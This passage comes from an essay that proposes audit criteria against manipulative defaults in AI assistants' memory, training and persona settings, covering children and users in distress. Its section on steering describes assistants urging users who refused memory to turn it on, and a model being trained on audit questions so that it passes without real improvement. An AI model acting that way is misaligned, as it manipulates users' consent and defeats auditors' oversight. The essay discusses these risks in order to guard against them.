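| Comprehension | 74% know that memory is on, and 61% know that training is | Fail |
| Separate decisions | Auditors could select all eight combinations | Pass |
| No unrelated loss | Refusing training leaves chat history and linked apps working | Pass |
| Full reversal | Turning memory off leaves old memories stored, with no offer to delete them | Fail |
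| Lasting settings | The test accounts are only two months old | Undecided |
| Honest popularity claims | The flow makes none | Pass |
| Open persona | The menu asks about the user's purpose without describing the voice that follows | Fail |

The flow passes three criteria, fails six and leaves one undecided. An auditor should publish the ten results without adding them up, because in a total an honest popularity claim could offset an unjustified training preset. A provider deciding what to fix needs the separate results, although a single score, such as ManipulationDetect's scale from 0 to 10, is useful for ranking many websites quickly.

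Replacing the memory notice with two equal buttons would correct both the effort and the direction for that setting. It would probably also help comprehension, because people are more likely to remember a question they had to answer. The training switch needs the same change.

### Fatigue and framing

The most practical objection to active choice is that people get tired of it, as they do with cookie banners. Lin estimates that if every website had a banner, the time spent on them would cost the average user about $4 a week. A single browser setting that applied everywhere would leave users $3.70 a week better off than even the best-designed banners.

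Lin's trial also tested whether frequent requests change people's answers. Half of the participants saw a banner at most once every ten minutes and the other half at most once an hour, and the difference had no significant effect on what they chose. The main drawback of frequent requests was the time they took. A sign-up that asks about memory, training and linking takes perhaps half a minute and happens only once. If people come to use many assistants, a phone-wide setting that each assistant had to follow would be better than answering the same three questions in every app.

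The second complaint is that active choice isn't neutral. Mills points out that options still have an order, and that shuffling them every time would make an interface very hard to use. This is right, but an auditor can randomize the order between users in the trial and measure its effect. A 4-point effect on acceptance, the largest in Lin's experiment, would be small beside the 36 points in the memory example. Wording could matter more, so the auditor should test at least two versions of the question. If acceptance is 58% with one wording and 75% with another, r rises from 50% to 74% and the justified-direction test has no clear answer. In that case, the provider should avoid presetting the option to "on". The other nine criteria don't depend on how people answer the question.

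Lin also reports a result that counts against always preferring "off" as the default. Among the designs that ask on every website, users did best with a banner that showed all the options plainly and treated closing it as acceptance, because most people accepted cookies when nothing steered them. The estimate leaves out how one person's data affects others, but it supports choosing between "on" and "off" based on evidence.

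### Preferences that form with use

A person who has never used memory may not know whether they want it. Lemken argues that long exposure to a default can shape the preferences that a designer later uses to justify it. Although 58% of users accept memory on the first day, the figure might have been 75% or 40% if they had been asked after a month.

This weakens the justified-direction test for memory and persona, and the 30-day follow-up can measure by how much. Suppose the provider asks everyone again after a month, and 75% of those who started with memory on want it, compared with 45% of those who started with it off. Users then have no settled preference for the default to match, so the provider should choose the option that is easier to undo. It would also be fair to turn memory on for a trial period and then ask users whether to keep it, as long as those who decline can erase what the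 assistant stored. The full-reversal test therefore becomes more important.

The objection has little force when the default is about training on users' chats. Users don't notice whether their chats are used for training, so a month with the setting on gives them no new basis for judging it. The criteria on comprehension, separate decisions, unrelated losses and lasting settings also still apply, because a person whose preferences are still forming needs to know what is on and be able to change it later.

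### Passing the test and steering anyway

A provider could meet every pass condition and still push people towards the answer it wants. Amazon Prime's cancellation pages had nearly equal click counts but used a great deal of persuasion. An assistant can push even more directly by recommending the setting in conversation. Poonsiriwong and colleagues cite a nationally representative trial with 6,474 participants in which up to 79% followed a chatbot's advice on health, careers or relationships after a twenty-minute conversation. If an assistant tells users who have refused memory that it could help more with memory on, many will probably agree to turn it on.

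Auditors should count such remarks as repeated requests in the lasting-settings test. They should also ask the assistant questions like "Should I turn on memory?" and check whether the answer mentions the drawbacks. A provider may train its model on the test questions, as Kran and colleagues recommend doing with DarkBench to make models safer. This training could improve the model generally or only teach it to pass the test. To guard against the latter, auditors can keep some questions secret and replace them each year.

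This objection applies most to equal effort and full inventory, because a designer can count taps and complete a list without giving up any influence over users. Comprehension and justified direction are harder to satisfy superficially, since they depend on what a random sample of users knows and chooses. But a provider could still bias the result if it wrote the active-choice question, so the auditor should write it.

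Mills also questions whether audits are needed, since many deceptive designs probably already break consumer law and regulators could enforce it. Enforcement would deal with the worst screens, but it wouldn't produce the active-choice figures, which no law discussed so far clearly requires a provider to collect.

### The cost of stricter defaults

Some people will lose useful features if providers turn more of them off by default. In the memory example, an "off" default leaves 36% of users without a feature they would have accepted, and many may never find it. Mills also worries that the threat of penalties could discourage companies from using helpful designs.

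The criteria allow a feature to be on by default if enough passive users would want it. In the memory example, the "on" preset would pass if r were 80%. The criteria also don't require a provider to supply a feature without the data it needs. They do prevent a provider from using inertia to collect data that most passive users would refuse to share. That may slow down its research, but the provider can still ask people for help.

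The objection counts against an overly cautious reading of the two-thirds threshold. If a feature stores little data and the data is easy to erase, as with remembering a preferred language, an unwanted setting does hardly more harm than a missing one. The threshold for such features should be about one-half, and a trial may take more effort than its result justifies. A provider could justify these presets with a sentence in its inventory.

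### Children and people in distress

Several pass conditions should change for users under 18. Most children's willingness to share their data is a poor reason to share it by default, because they may not foresee the consequences and the data can outlast their childhood. Training, account linking and simulated emotion should therefore be off by default, regardless of the three-arm trial's results. Children of the relevant ages should take the comprehension test after reading the same screens, and the pass mark should stay at 90%. Children's sign-ups should not include popularity claims, even true ones, because the wish to fit in can be strong at that age. Full reversal should include the right to erase everything in one step on reaching adulthood.

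People in distress are harder to protect with a special setting, because a provider can't identify them at sign-up. Someone may open an account when calm and return in a crisis months later. Trying to detect distress means analysing some of the most sensitive things people write, which creates its own privacy problem. Applying most of the protection to everyone is simpler. Memory should leave out health and similar topics unless the user asks for them, as Claude's does, and no persona should make a user feel guilty about leaving.

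Some criteria can depend on the conversation. When a user talks about suicide, abuse or a recent death, the assistant should not ask for account access, suggest turning on memory or advertise a subscription. If the user agrees to share more data during such a conversation, the permission should expire after a few days unless they confirm it, but a refusal should remain in effect. Auditors can test this with scripted conversations. *AI Watchdog* suggests looking closely at users who trust AI more, since participants with higher trust were also more likely to follow the steered recommendations. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) discusses measuring manipulation that targets people's vulnerabilities.

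An average comprehension score can hide poor results among vulnerable users. If 5% of a sample are in distress and only half of them understand that memory is on, the overall score still reaches about 90% if 92% of everyone else answers correctly. An auditor should therefore recruit enough vulnerable participants, with their informed consent and suitable support, to report their results separately, and should pass the flow only if this group also meets the required score.
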